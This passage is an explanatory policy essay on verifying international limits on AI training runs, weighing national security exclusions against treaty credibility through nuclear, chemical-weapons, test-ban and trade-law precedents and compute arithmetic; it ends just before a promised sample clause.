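Companies in China already face more official scrutiny. Regulators there can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside laboratories with the same access as employees. As of September 2026, no American regulation required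 this. Such evaluators could help with managed access by examining the secret material themselves and answering a foreign inspector's questions without showing it, though the foreign government would still have to trust them.

### Does more assurance always expose more?

Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, that these measures may work against one another. Each further check can reveal valuable information, and hiding that information leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more checks. He thinks better AI makes the problem worse, because software that finds violations can also find secrets in the same data.

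His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size. Companies would keep records that show any tampering, and a joint body would compare those records with the declared chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Even totals with no names or code attached might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, the totals might show when a laboratory planned to release a new model. A government would also have to worry about what a more capable AI system could learn from the same data ten years later.

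The first part of the argument is true of only some checks. Suppose inspectors want to know whether a data centre has exceeded a compute cap. The host could send them an hourly count of busy chips, which comes to 8,760 figures a year. A rival could use these to work out when each large run started, stopped or failed. A trusted device could instead read the same figures and send a yes or no every three months. If the device worked properly, the four answers a year would provide as much assurance about the cap as the 8,760 figures and reveal much less. Weighing uranium at Brazil's covered centrifuge plant similarly provided assurance while revealing less.

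But until such a device is secure enough for both governments to rely on, inspectors who want the same assurance must look at more of the raw figures, so Daley's trade-off still applies. He wants monitoring to have what he calls *filterability*, meaning that the host can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it unproven that AI monitoring could do this against a determined government, and the current state of the technology supports his view.

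The danger from future analysis is easier to reduce. Inspectors could keep only a fingerprint of each log, while the host kept the log itself in a sealed store. A future AI system can't extract much from a fingerprint. If a dispute arose years later, the host could produce the log, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. If the host refused, the inspectors could report that. The host could also use its own AI systems to check what a report would reveal before sending it.

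No filter can hide a location that the agreement requires a country to declare. The MIRI draft's register would list every large cluster in the United States, and the paper describes it as an advantage that other countries could disable these clusters more easily if the agreement broke down. The Pentagon would see the register as a list of targets. Listing adds little risk for the biggest commercial data centres, because their size and power use are hard to hide and, according to the paper, intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s. The added risk is greater for smaller military and intelligence sites that a rival has not yet found.

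Governments can also choose a rule that requires less access. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which the inspections were meant to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with chip counts at large commercial data centres, which inspectors can already carry out, and leave workload logs and model weights for later. This would expose much less information but offer little protection against a secret training run.

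## What would a national security exclusion do to an AI agreement?

A national security exclusion would permanently exempt military and intelligence computing from an AI agreement. Without one, an agreement could begin with commercial data centres and add military and intelligence computing later. Governments have already written such exclusions into AI laws, although none of these laws provides for foreign inspectors.

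### Exclusions in existing AI law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty obliges governments to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3(2), however, a government "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities will respect international law and the country's democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

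Article 3(3) also leaves out research on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This makes some sense in a human rights treaty, because an unreleased model affects few people. In an agreement on training runs, the same words would exempt most of what inspectors need to check.

The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). It needs five ratifications to come into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026).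 In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, Hoxtell (2025) considers American ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI products and their uses, has a similar exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" makes this narrower than the convention's "related to". If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still applies to that system, as the law's preamble confirms. A government could argue that the army's version relates to national security and ignore the convention for that version.

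Both exclusions also cover private contractors. The AI Act applies its exemption whatever type of organisation does the work, and the convention's official commentary takes the same approach, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024).

### Who wanted the exclusions?

European governments insisted on national security exclusions. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only military uses. Member states replied that intelligence and security work had to stay outside as well, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each of them. The same argument decided the EU's position on the convention. A paper from the Council of the EU (2022), where the member states' governments meet, included an option stating that national security should remain each country's sole responsibility.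 The Commission, which negotiated for the EU, never received a mandate to include national security in the convention.

American officials, by contrast, wanted the convention to cover national security uses, according to participants Hoxtell interviewed. This was partly because any country could eventually join. If the convention exempted those uses, China could join and continue using AI for repression in the name of security. The Americans gave way when the Europeans would not change their position.

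This is a surprising position for the country that had demanded the nuclear exclusion. It was also an easy one to take, because the convention provides for no inspections. American agencies would have had to follow human rights principles, many of which already bound them, without showing a foreign inspector anything. The episode is little evidence of what Washington would accept if an agreement opened American data centres to inspection, but it shows that American officials understood how another country might use an exclusion.

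Civil society groups objected throughout. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asked governments to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, complained that anything a government did with AI "under the umbrella of 'national security'" would escape both the convention and the AI Act.

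The most detailed objection to a blanket exemption came from the Council of Europe's own conference of non-governmental organisations (CINGO), in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). The European Convention on Human Rights already lets governments restrict some rights for national security, but each restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. CINGO wanted the AI convention either to use this test or not to mention national security. Supporters of the exemption had answered that the human rights convention would apply anyway, but CINGO pointed out that it would not bind the United States, Canada, Japan or other countries outside Europe.

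CINGO's proposal resembles managed access, since a government would have to justify each restriction rather than remove a whole field from the treaty. The campaigners didn't get this proposal adopted, but they did secure the wording about international law in Article 3(2). That wording mainly restates duties governments already have, and nobody inspects the excluded activities for compliance.

### Why might the nuclear precedent not carry over?

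Other countries lost little from the nuclear exclusion because the IAEA was not trying to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, other governments would want to know what American laboratories were building. If the agreement capped the size of training runs, a hidden run in the United States would be among the most serious violations possible, and an exclusion could cover the activity that inspectors were looking for. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a closer comparison, because it applies the same ban to every member.

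The nuclear exclusion also had a fairly clear physical boundary. The United States makes warheads at a small number of government sites, and power companies have no reason to store warheads with their fuel. AI has no such boundary, because companies that sell models to the public also supply the military. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic also announced versions of its Claude models in June 2025 for agencies handling classified information. Early in 2026 the department had a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the department's classified network.

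The government can also treat a commercial model as a security matter after its release. According to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to handle its newest models as export-controlled goods, and the company withdrew them from public release. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, appeared in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Officials who consider a model too sensitive for foreign customers might well object to foreign inspectors examining it.

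Even people who want to separate civilian and military AI have trouble defining the two. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body for civilian AI only. It defines civilian AI as everything except systems "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as intelligence, but elsewhere it bases the distinction on how people use the technology. A commercial model rented by an intelligence agency would be civilian under the first definition, because a company built it on its own initiative, but not under the second, because the agency uses it for intelligence work.

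A negotiator could base the exclusion on who builds a model or on what it is used for, and each test leaves a different gap. Under the first, the Defense Department can exempt a training run by putting it under its own authority. Under the second, one classified customer might be enough to exempt a model with millions of ordinary users. If the exclusion were read as broadly as the Defense Department reads the nuclear one, a commercial data centre could qualify because it is used to plan deliveries for the army.

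The results of excluded work can also be used outside the excluded site. An agency could train a model on its own chips and give the weights to a company, which would then run the model in a data centre that inspectors visit regularly. The inspectors would find no record of a forbidden training run there because it took place at a site they could not enter. Moving weapons-grade uranium from an excluded plant to a civilian one would require physical transport, which inspectors might detect.

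### How much training could an exclusion hide?

The harm from an exclusion depends on how many chips it covers and how large a training run the agreement forbids. A simple formula gives the computing work that a group of chips can do:

*total compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed achieved × time*

Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so assume each averages 40 percent of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip then does about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Dividing the agreement's limit by this figure gives the number of chips a government would need to reach the limit in 90 days.

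The last column uses El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the Energy Department built for nuclear weapons work. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with a peak speed close to the one assumed here.

| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Time needed by 10,000 chips | Time needed by El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 8 years | 21 months |
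| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 9½ months | 65 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 29 days | 6½ days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | 3 days | 16 hours |

At a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, other governments could tolerate an exclusion for El Capitan fairly easily, because one forbidden run would displace the machine's weapons work for 21 months. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law, a forbidden run would take about two months. At 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, it could be finished overnight.

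The number of chips that a government can safely exclude falls in proportion to the limit. At the lowest limit in the table, even an exclusion for 320 chips, which would fill only a few rows of racks, is too large. No intelligence agency that makes serious use of AI could work with so few chips. A strict limit is therefore incompatible with a broad exclusion, however the exclusion is worded.

Three changes to these assumptions would each reduce the number of chips needed, making an exclusion more dangerous. A patient government could spread a run over a year, which would cut the chips needed by three quarters, to about 80,000 for a 10<sup>27</sup> run and 80 for a 10<sup>24</sup> run. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed. Scher and colleagues also assume that each H100 achieves about two and a half times the speed used here, partly because developers can train with less precise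 arithmetic. This would reduce the 320,000 chips to about 130,000.

Other difficulties would slow a violator down. El Capitan was designed for physics simulations, so a team would need time to adapt it to a large training run. Chips in several excluded buildings would also need fast connections to work together as one cluster. If the connections were slow, the country's total number of excluded chips would overstate the largest run the government could hide. But inspectors couldn't check those connections, so a cautious rival would probably assume they were fast.

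El Capitan is also unlikely to remain the largest machine that the United States wants to exclude. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI data centres for American government customers, with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government services. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, that capacity could power about 870,000 chips. Amazon has not said how much of it will handle classified work, but even half of those chips could exceed a 10<sup>27</sup> limit in less than 90 days.

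Most of the excluded chips would probably run finished models for government staff. The operator could switch them to training without any change visible to satellites. As armed forces use more AI, they will need more chips in classified buildings, so the amount of training an exclusion could hide will grow even if nobody plans to cheat.

The problem is worse when excluded chips share a building with chips that inspectors can check. Suppose an agreement limits runs to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a company has 200,000 chips in one data centre and rents 40,000 of them to the Pentagon. Inspectors examine the logs for the other 160,000 and find nothing wrong, but the Pentagon's 40,000 could complete a forbidden run in 72 days. If the exclusion also prevented inspectors from counting those chips, they could not tell whether there were 40,000 or 80,000, and the company could move work into the excluded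 area whenever it expected a visit.

### Could China claim the same exclusion?

Countries without nuclear weapons could not claim the American nuclear exclusion, but China would be unlikely to accept such inequality in an AI agreement. If the United States could exclude a data centre on its own authority, China would demand the same right. If the treaty gave both countries that right, China would not need to copy American law the way India probably did with chemical inspections.

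American officials would then have to judge China's excluded sites by the standard they had asked China to accept for American sites. A Chinese ministry could declare that a laboratory with 50,000 chips was doing defence research and refuse to discuss it. Chinese policy encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, so the claim might be true. The laboratory could be developing software to guide drones or training a model far above the limit, and American inspectors would have no right to find out which.

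Reciprocal exclusions can also undermine an agreement that both governments intend to keep. Suppose each excludes 32,000 chips and never uses them to exceed the cap. Neither can see how the other uses its excluded chips, but each knows they could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 90 days. A cautious general in either country might recommend starting a secret run in case the other side has already begun. If both countries did so, the cap would still bind their companies while their armed forces raced each other.

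If the exclusion exempted sites from the cap, neither government would break the agreement by conducting a secret run above the cap at those sites. Negotiators could instead keep the cap in force everywhere and bar only inspectors from the excluded sites. Such a run would then be a violation, which might discourage officials who take the law seriously or fear a whistleblower. The other country would still be unable to detect it by inspection.

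### How did a similar clause work in trade law?

Governments have long experience with a security exception in trade law. Countries that invoke it claim the right to decide for themselves whether it applies. Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, trade in arms or military supplies, or a "war or other emergency in international relations".

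For decades governments rarely invoked Article XXI, the GATT's security exception. In 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports on the ground that its army needed a domestic supply of boots in wartime, which caused widespread amusement and some alarm. In 1985 the United States relied on the exception when it imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua. A GATT panel heard Nicaragua's complaint, but the United States had insisted on a mandate that did not allow the panel to examine whether the security claim was justified.

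Governments' restraint had kept the exception narrow, but that restraint weakened in the late 2010s. Russia invoked Article XXI to defend limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Saudi Arabia used a matching clause in another WTO agreement during its dispute with Qatar. In 2018, the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, including on imports from allies, and said the tariffs were necessary for national security.

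In April 2019 a WTO panel ruled in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* that a government cannot decide entirely for itself whether a security exception applies. The words "which it considers" in the exception let a country decide what its security requires, but a panel can check whether a war or emergency exists, whether the country is invoking the exception in good faith, and whether the measure has some plausible connection to the interest it names. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency. The United States was not a party to the dispute but had told the panel that the panel had no authority to review Russia's claim.

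The US steel and aluminium tariffs fared worse at the WTO. In December 2022, panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found that global overproduction of steel did not amount to an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings, said it would not let the WTO review its national security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings therefore never took effect.

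Also in December 2022, China complained to the WTO about American limits on exports of advanced chips. The United States answered that these were national security measures, which WTO panels could not review. A dispute over an excluded data centre could easily go the same way, since it would involve the same technology and the same two governments.

An outside judge would have even less basis for reviewing a use of the nuclear exclusion than a use of Article XXI, the trade clause. Article XXI lists circumstances, such as an emergency, that a panel can check against events. The Additional Protocol has no such list, and the United States told the IAEA that no one else could interpret the exclusion, much as it later argued about Article XXI.

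Tariffs are public, so the countries they harm can calculate their losses and respond with tariffs of their own. Several did this to the United States in 2018 without waiting for a ruling. AI inspections would lack this protection. If a government excludes a data centre from inspection, its rivals cannot tell whether they have lost anything, so they may respond too weakly if the exclusion hides a violation, or too strongly if it doesn't.

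### What is the case for an exclusion?

Without an exclusion, the United States might refuse to join, since it backed away even from its own 1984 offer to open its military sites to chemical inspectors. The Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency are very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a classified data centre. An agreement that covers American companies but not American intelligence agencies would still be better than a complete one that the United States never signs.

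An agreement that covered only civilian AI could still be valuable because companies do most of the leading work. Trager and colleagues noted that private industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022, and they expected serious risks to appear first in the civilian sector. They thought military arms control was desirable but would be slow. Rules for companies could begin sooner and be used to test methods that governments might later accept for their armed forces.

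The proposal also avoids some of the exposure that makes an exclusion attractive. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, and each country would regulate its own laboratories. American officials would inspect OpenAI, for example, and the international body would check whether American regulation met its standards. Other countries could refuse to import products that depended on AI from an uncertified country. A government might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, though its rivals would have to trust its regulators.

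The case for an exclusion is strongest when an agreement's rules are modest. If companies only have to test models before releasing them to the public, exempting a military model that is never released does little to undermine the rule. An exclusion also does little harm to a system of declarations meant to show how the commercial industry is developing. Neither requirement gives a company much reason to move its work into a classified facility.

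A strict cap would give a company a strong reason to move work into the excluded sector. Suppose the agreement stops the company from training a larger model for its customers, but the Defense Department may still order one. The company could keep its best researchers busy on the government's model and apply what they learned to smaller commercial models. The excluded sector, which was small when the negotiators measured it, would grow because of the agreement, and the claim that most leading AI is civilian would become less true each year.

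Supporters could reply that the cap would still slow progress. A classified programme has fewer paying customers, and many researchers cannot or will not get a security clearance. The Pentagon would have to ask Congress for money that companies now raise from investors. These obstacles might matter more than anything in the treaty's text, but they would be much weaker if a government believed its rival was already using the exclusion to build something decisive.

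### Would an exclusion satisfy opponents of an agreement?

A national security exclusion would not satisfy Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, who oppose any arms control for AI. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants an agreement because it is behind in chips and leading models, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also expect that American companies would obey the rules because American courts would enforce them, while Chinese leaders would make sure that China did not comply.

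They compare China with Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces after the First World War. Other governments knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. Better access to Chinese data centres would not solve this problem, because a government that learns of a violation must still be willing to act.

Their argument about verification is less convincing. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a strong objection to rules about how people use a model, but a much weaker one to a cap on training, because a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months needs buildings, power and equipment that inspectors can examine. According to their note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based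 on a conversation with one of them, and both edited it. That does not make the argument wrong, but the section asserts that chips and model weights cannot be subject to inspections or ceilings, and it does not discuss the methods that other researchers have proposed.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools, software and access to cloud computing. They admit that existing controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggling would also be a problem for an inspection agreement, since smuggled chips would probably be missing from China's declaration. But stricter export controls also require governments to know where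 chips are and who is using them, so Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on some of the same monitoring that they consider hopeless in a treaty.

An exclusion would address a common American objection to inspection, that foreigners might learn military secrets. It would not address Dodge and Hochberg's main complaint, that an agreement would slow American companies down. They want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", and a cap on civilian laboratories alone would still prevent that.

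## Can an exclusion be limited so that an AI agreement stays credible?

An exclusion does less harm to an agreement if the other parties know how much it covers and can check that it covers no more. The American nuclear exclusion has no such limit, but the test-ban treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999 does, and that treaty is the nearest model for AI.

### Cap the size

Under the test-ban treaty, a country that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can ask for an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, stretching no more than 50 kilometres in any direction, according to FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an analysis that sets out the American reading of the rules. Inside that area the host may declare "restricted-access sites". The treaty's Protocol, as published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to run the inspections, limits them as follows:

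- Each site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all of them together at most 50.
- Sites must lie at least 20 metres apart and have clear boundaries that inspectors can reach.
- The host must show the team leader each site's size and boundaries by the time the team asks to enter.
- Inspectors may place equipment right up to the boundary and look at anything in the open beyond it.

The host's allowance of 50 square kilometres is 5 percent of the largest possible inspection area. To use all of it, the host would need at least 13 sites, with gaps between them that inspectors could walk through. If a site is a square of 4 square kilometres, no point inside is more than a kilometre from the boundary. But the allowance stays the same even if the inspection area is smaller, so if inspectors asked for only 100 square kilometres, the host could close half of it.

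Inspectors must first try to answer their question from outside. If they show credibly that they need to enter, the host must admit some of them for specific tasks, but may cover sensitive objects. The Protocol gives the host "the right to make the final decision" on access, taking its treaty obligations into account. The United States interprets this as allowing the host to refuse access in exceptional cases. The cap limits how much a host can close off, but it doesn't guarantee that inspectors will get in.

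The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The only evidence on how the cap works therefore comes from exercises. The largest with published results took place in Jordan in 2014, and Mackby, who was a technical observer, described it in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015). Forty inspectors had about a month to search 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea for signs of a test by "Maridia", a fictional country.

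The inspectors narrowed their search to two places, one of them an old quarry. When Maridia noticed their interest, it declared a restricted-access site there, citing security risks. The inspectors could still see a pipe with wires coming out of it, cracked buildings and freshly ploughed land. Satellite photographs showed that the road had recently been upgraded. Maridia then delayed a drilling machine for a few days. Once the machine arrived, the inspectors drew gas from the soil at the quarry and found forms of xenon and argon that one expert called strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

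John Walker, who led the evaluation, gave a preliminary verdict that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms", according to IPS. The organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, made a much stronger claim in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), calling it "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. The exercise can't support that claim, because its designers had added the radioactive gas to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. It shows that the team could collect and process samples, but not that gas from a real explosion would have reached the drill. It is also unclear from Mackby's account whether the drill stood inside the restricted site or beside it.

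The delays could also have mattered more in a real case, because xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days. A Maridian official told the inspectors that permission for the drilling machine would usually take three weeks. Only about 6 percent of the gas would have remained by then.

The Acronym Institute reported that in an earlier exercise the host, "Arcania", closed several areas for reasons ranging from national security to old contamination and unexploded shells. A cap is useful against such a host because inspectors can measure what it has closed without having to judge its reasons.

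For AI, negotiators would have to cap chips or electricity instead of land, since one building can hold enough chips for a forbidden run. They could set the cap so that all of a country's excluded chips, working together without a break, would need a year to reach the limit on a training run. With the chip speed and power use assumed for the earlier estimates, that gives these allowances:

| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Chips a country may exclude in total | Power they would draw |
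|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 80,000 | 120 megawatts |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8,000 | 12 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 800 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 | 0.12 megawatts |

Limiting the exclusion to a percentage of a country's chips would be a poor substitute for a fixed number. If a country had two million chips, 5 percent would be 100,000, which could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month. Negotiators could also copy the rule about separate sites by capping the number of excluded chips in each building and allowing only slow connections between buildings, so that a government could not easily join the chips into one cluster.

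A fixed allowance of chips permits more computing as chips improve. The treaty should therefore count chips by speed, so that a chip twice as fast counts as two. That would not help if developers learned to build equally capable models with half the compute, so the parties would also have to lower the allowance from time to time. The Energy Department would be the first to object, because its El Capitan supercomputer alone has more than five times the allowance at 10<sup>26</sup>.

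### Keep the limit and protect only the information

An agreement could instead apply the limit on training to every site and restrict only what inspectors can learn there. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, since its ban applies even in a secret aircraft plant. The test-ban Protocol uses the same idea more narrowly. A host may restrict radiation measurements to whether relevant kinds of radiation are present, so inspectors can check for a nuclear test without getting a full profile of what the site contains.

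At an intelligence agency's data centre, a sealed device could report only whether any run had exceeded the limit. Limiting the connections between groups of chips is cruder but available sooner. To check this, the agency could cover everything except the cables and let an inspector trace them.

The agency's security officers would probably object to both, but more strongly to the device. It would be attached to a classified network, and because a rival had helped design it, the officers would have to prove that it had no hidden way of sending data out. Tracing cables avoids that problem, but an operator could change the cables after the inspector left. Seals on the cable cabinets would help, if the agency could accept not rewiring its machines between visits.

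### Count the excluded chips

The other parties could accept a secret site more easily if they knew how many chips it held. New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, combined data exchanges with partial inspections. As IPG-Journal, a German journal of international politics, points out, neither side opened its whole arsenal, and the system took decades of negotiation to build.

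Inspectors could estimate the number of chips at excluded sites by subtracting the chips they find at open sites from the total a country has acquired, but a small error in that total can be larger than the excluded stock. Suppose a country has acquired five million chips and inspectors find 4.96 million at open sites, which leaves 40,000 at excluded sites. If the purchase records are wrong by 1 percent, the error is 50,000 chips.

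Counting chips on their way in would be more accurate. The host could deliver new chips to an ordinary warehouse, where inspectors would record the serial numbers before the host drove the chips to an undisclosed address. When a chip broke, the host would bring it back to the warehouse. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of AI hardware with a unique identity for each item, which would support this count.

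Counting chips at the warehouse would miss those already in classified buildings when the agreement began, and any that a government smuggled in or made in an undeclared factory. For the chips already in place, the parties would have to accept a figure on trust or wait until the host replaced the equipment. Intelligence agencies would also dislike giving a total, because a sudden increase could reveal a new programme. The parties could let them report a range, such as 6,000 to 8,000 chips, as long as the top of the range stayed under the cap.

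### Require evidence from outside the walls

Like the CWC, the test-ban Protocol requires only "every reasonable effort" to offer alternative means. The Protocol applies this duty to flights over sensitive places as well as to visits.

An AI agreement could be more exact by listing acceptable evidence in advance. For an excluded data centre, the list might include a meter on the incoming power line, a check on the capacity of the outside connections, and the serial-number records. The host would have to provide at least two of these within a fixed time.

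The power meter would show roughly how many chips the building could be running and how much computation they could do, but not what the work was. If a government had declared 8,000 chips and the line delivered 40 megawatts, the building could be running about 27,000. If the line never delivered more than 12 megawatts, the chips could do at most a quarter of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in 90 days.

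An on-site generator could supply electricity that the meter doesn't record, though it would need fuel and give off heat that satellites might notice. The agency would worry that hourly readings show when its analysts are busiest. Reporting a single total every three months would mostly address this, and inspectors would still learn how much computing the site could have done.

### Make a leader sign, and make the exclusion expire

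Under the US nuclear protocol, any of six agencies can exclude a place, and the Defense Department excludes one when it lacks the information to decide. An AI agreement could reverse that default by excluding nothing until the head of government signs a notice stating how many chips it covers. The notice would lapse after two years unless renewed.

American law requires the President to notify Congress before changing the list of declared nuclear sites, but those notices stay within the US government. In an AI agreement, notices of exclusion would also go to the other parties.

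If the president had to sign each exclusion notice, a company could no longer exclude its work from verification by persuading one Pentagon office to call it sensitive. A president who signed a false notice could not blame a junior official, although a determined one would sign it anyway. The larger danger over time is that signing becomes routine. If aides present 20 renewals together every second January, the president will probably sign them all. A rule that total excluded capacity must fall unless the president gives a new reason would make renewal less automatic, but the armed forces would resist it as their use of AI grew.

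### Let a panel judge the pattern

Governments are unlikely to let outsiders judge whether a particular secret deserves protection. The United States refused to let the WTO judge its national security claim even for steel tariffs. But outsiders can sometimes judge whether a government uses a right too often, even if they don't know its reasons.

The test-ban Protocol provides a check on a country's right to reject inspectors. A country may, without giving a reason, reject any inspector before an inspection begins. If it rejects so many that the organisation cannot form a proper team, the Director-General must take the matter to the treaty's Executive Council, as FAS explains. The council can then deal with the effect of the rejections, regardless of the reasons for them.

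A panel on AI exclusions could likewise look only at numbers and conduct. It would ask whether a government had stayed within its allowance, whether it had offered the required evidence, and whether it tended to close sites to inspection just after inspectors showed interest. Each side might appoint one member, and those two would choose a third from another country.

The third member would have the deciding vote and would face heavy pressure from both governments. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to let the panel order anyone to open a building. A panel that could only publish its findings would be easier for them to accept. A public finding of overuse would at least give other parties grounds to respond before they had proof of a forbidden run.

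### Use satellites for what inspectors cannot reach

Diplomats use the term *national technical means* for satellites and other intelligence methods that a country runs for itself. In the Jordan exercise, satellite photographs of the road to the quarry added to the evidence from the ground.

Overhead imagery can show an analyst a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what the chips are doing or whether the operator has replaced old chips with faster ones. The test-ban treaty also has a network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect signs of explosions. AI training produces no comparable signs that instruments could detect from another continent.

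By one estimate, intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s, so how much satellites could help depends on where the compute limit is set. At a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, agencies might notice a violator well before it built a cluster as large as the 80,000-chip allowance. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the entire allowance could sit in one building that they might miss.

Smaller countries without good satellites would object to relying on satellite evidence, because they would have to take American or Chinese accusations on trust. The accuser might also hold back its best pictures to protect its methods, as American law requires in some chemical weapons cases.

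### Would a different kind of agreement avoid the problem?

The civilian-only plan from Trager and colleagues borrows from the bodies that set common standards for aviation, shipping and action against money laundering. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries, as well as refusing imports that depend on those countries' AI.

A country must enforce these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Sanctions usually weaken because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own access to the market, so members could safely avoid enforcing the rules only if they coordinated.

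Trade penalties do little to constrain military models, because no one exports them. The proposal excludes military AI without a cap. Its supporters could reduce the danger by making certification depend on a count of military chips, but that would require the hardware register and bring back the Pentagon's objections, which the civilian approach had avoided.

A second approach is to inspect only a few models. IPG-Journal argues that countries need to open only the models and datasets most likely to pose security risks. This would protect many more secrets than searching whole data centres. But a government that chooses which of its models are tested can leave out the dangerous one, just as a host can keep inspectors out of the rooms that contain evidence. The parties could instead require tests of every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but they would then have to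 detect all large training runs, including secret ones.

The article considers distrust a bigger obstacle than technology and cites Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as an example. In 2018 Huawei agreed to a technical review by British security agencies and set up a centre in Brussels to show its source code. Many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment for political reasons. This suggests that careful inspection rules may not win consent by themselves. The article also expects poorer countries to oppose another regime that gives the leading powers special rights. A chip allowance that only two or three governments could use would invite that complaint.

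Two articles in the online journal Just Security are more optimistic about restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways they can verify, report and have independently audited.

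An unlimited exclusion would make an AI agreement less credible. Restraint is much riskier for China if it can't tell whether the Pentagon is also restraining itself, and an auditor can't vouch for a building he may not enter or measure. A small exclusion covering a known number of chips is easier to reconcile with a credible agreement, because the auditor could at least report the most computing those chips could have done.

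### A sample clause

A clause for an agreement that limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might combine these ideas as follows:

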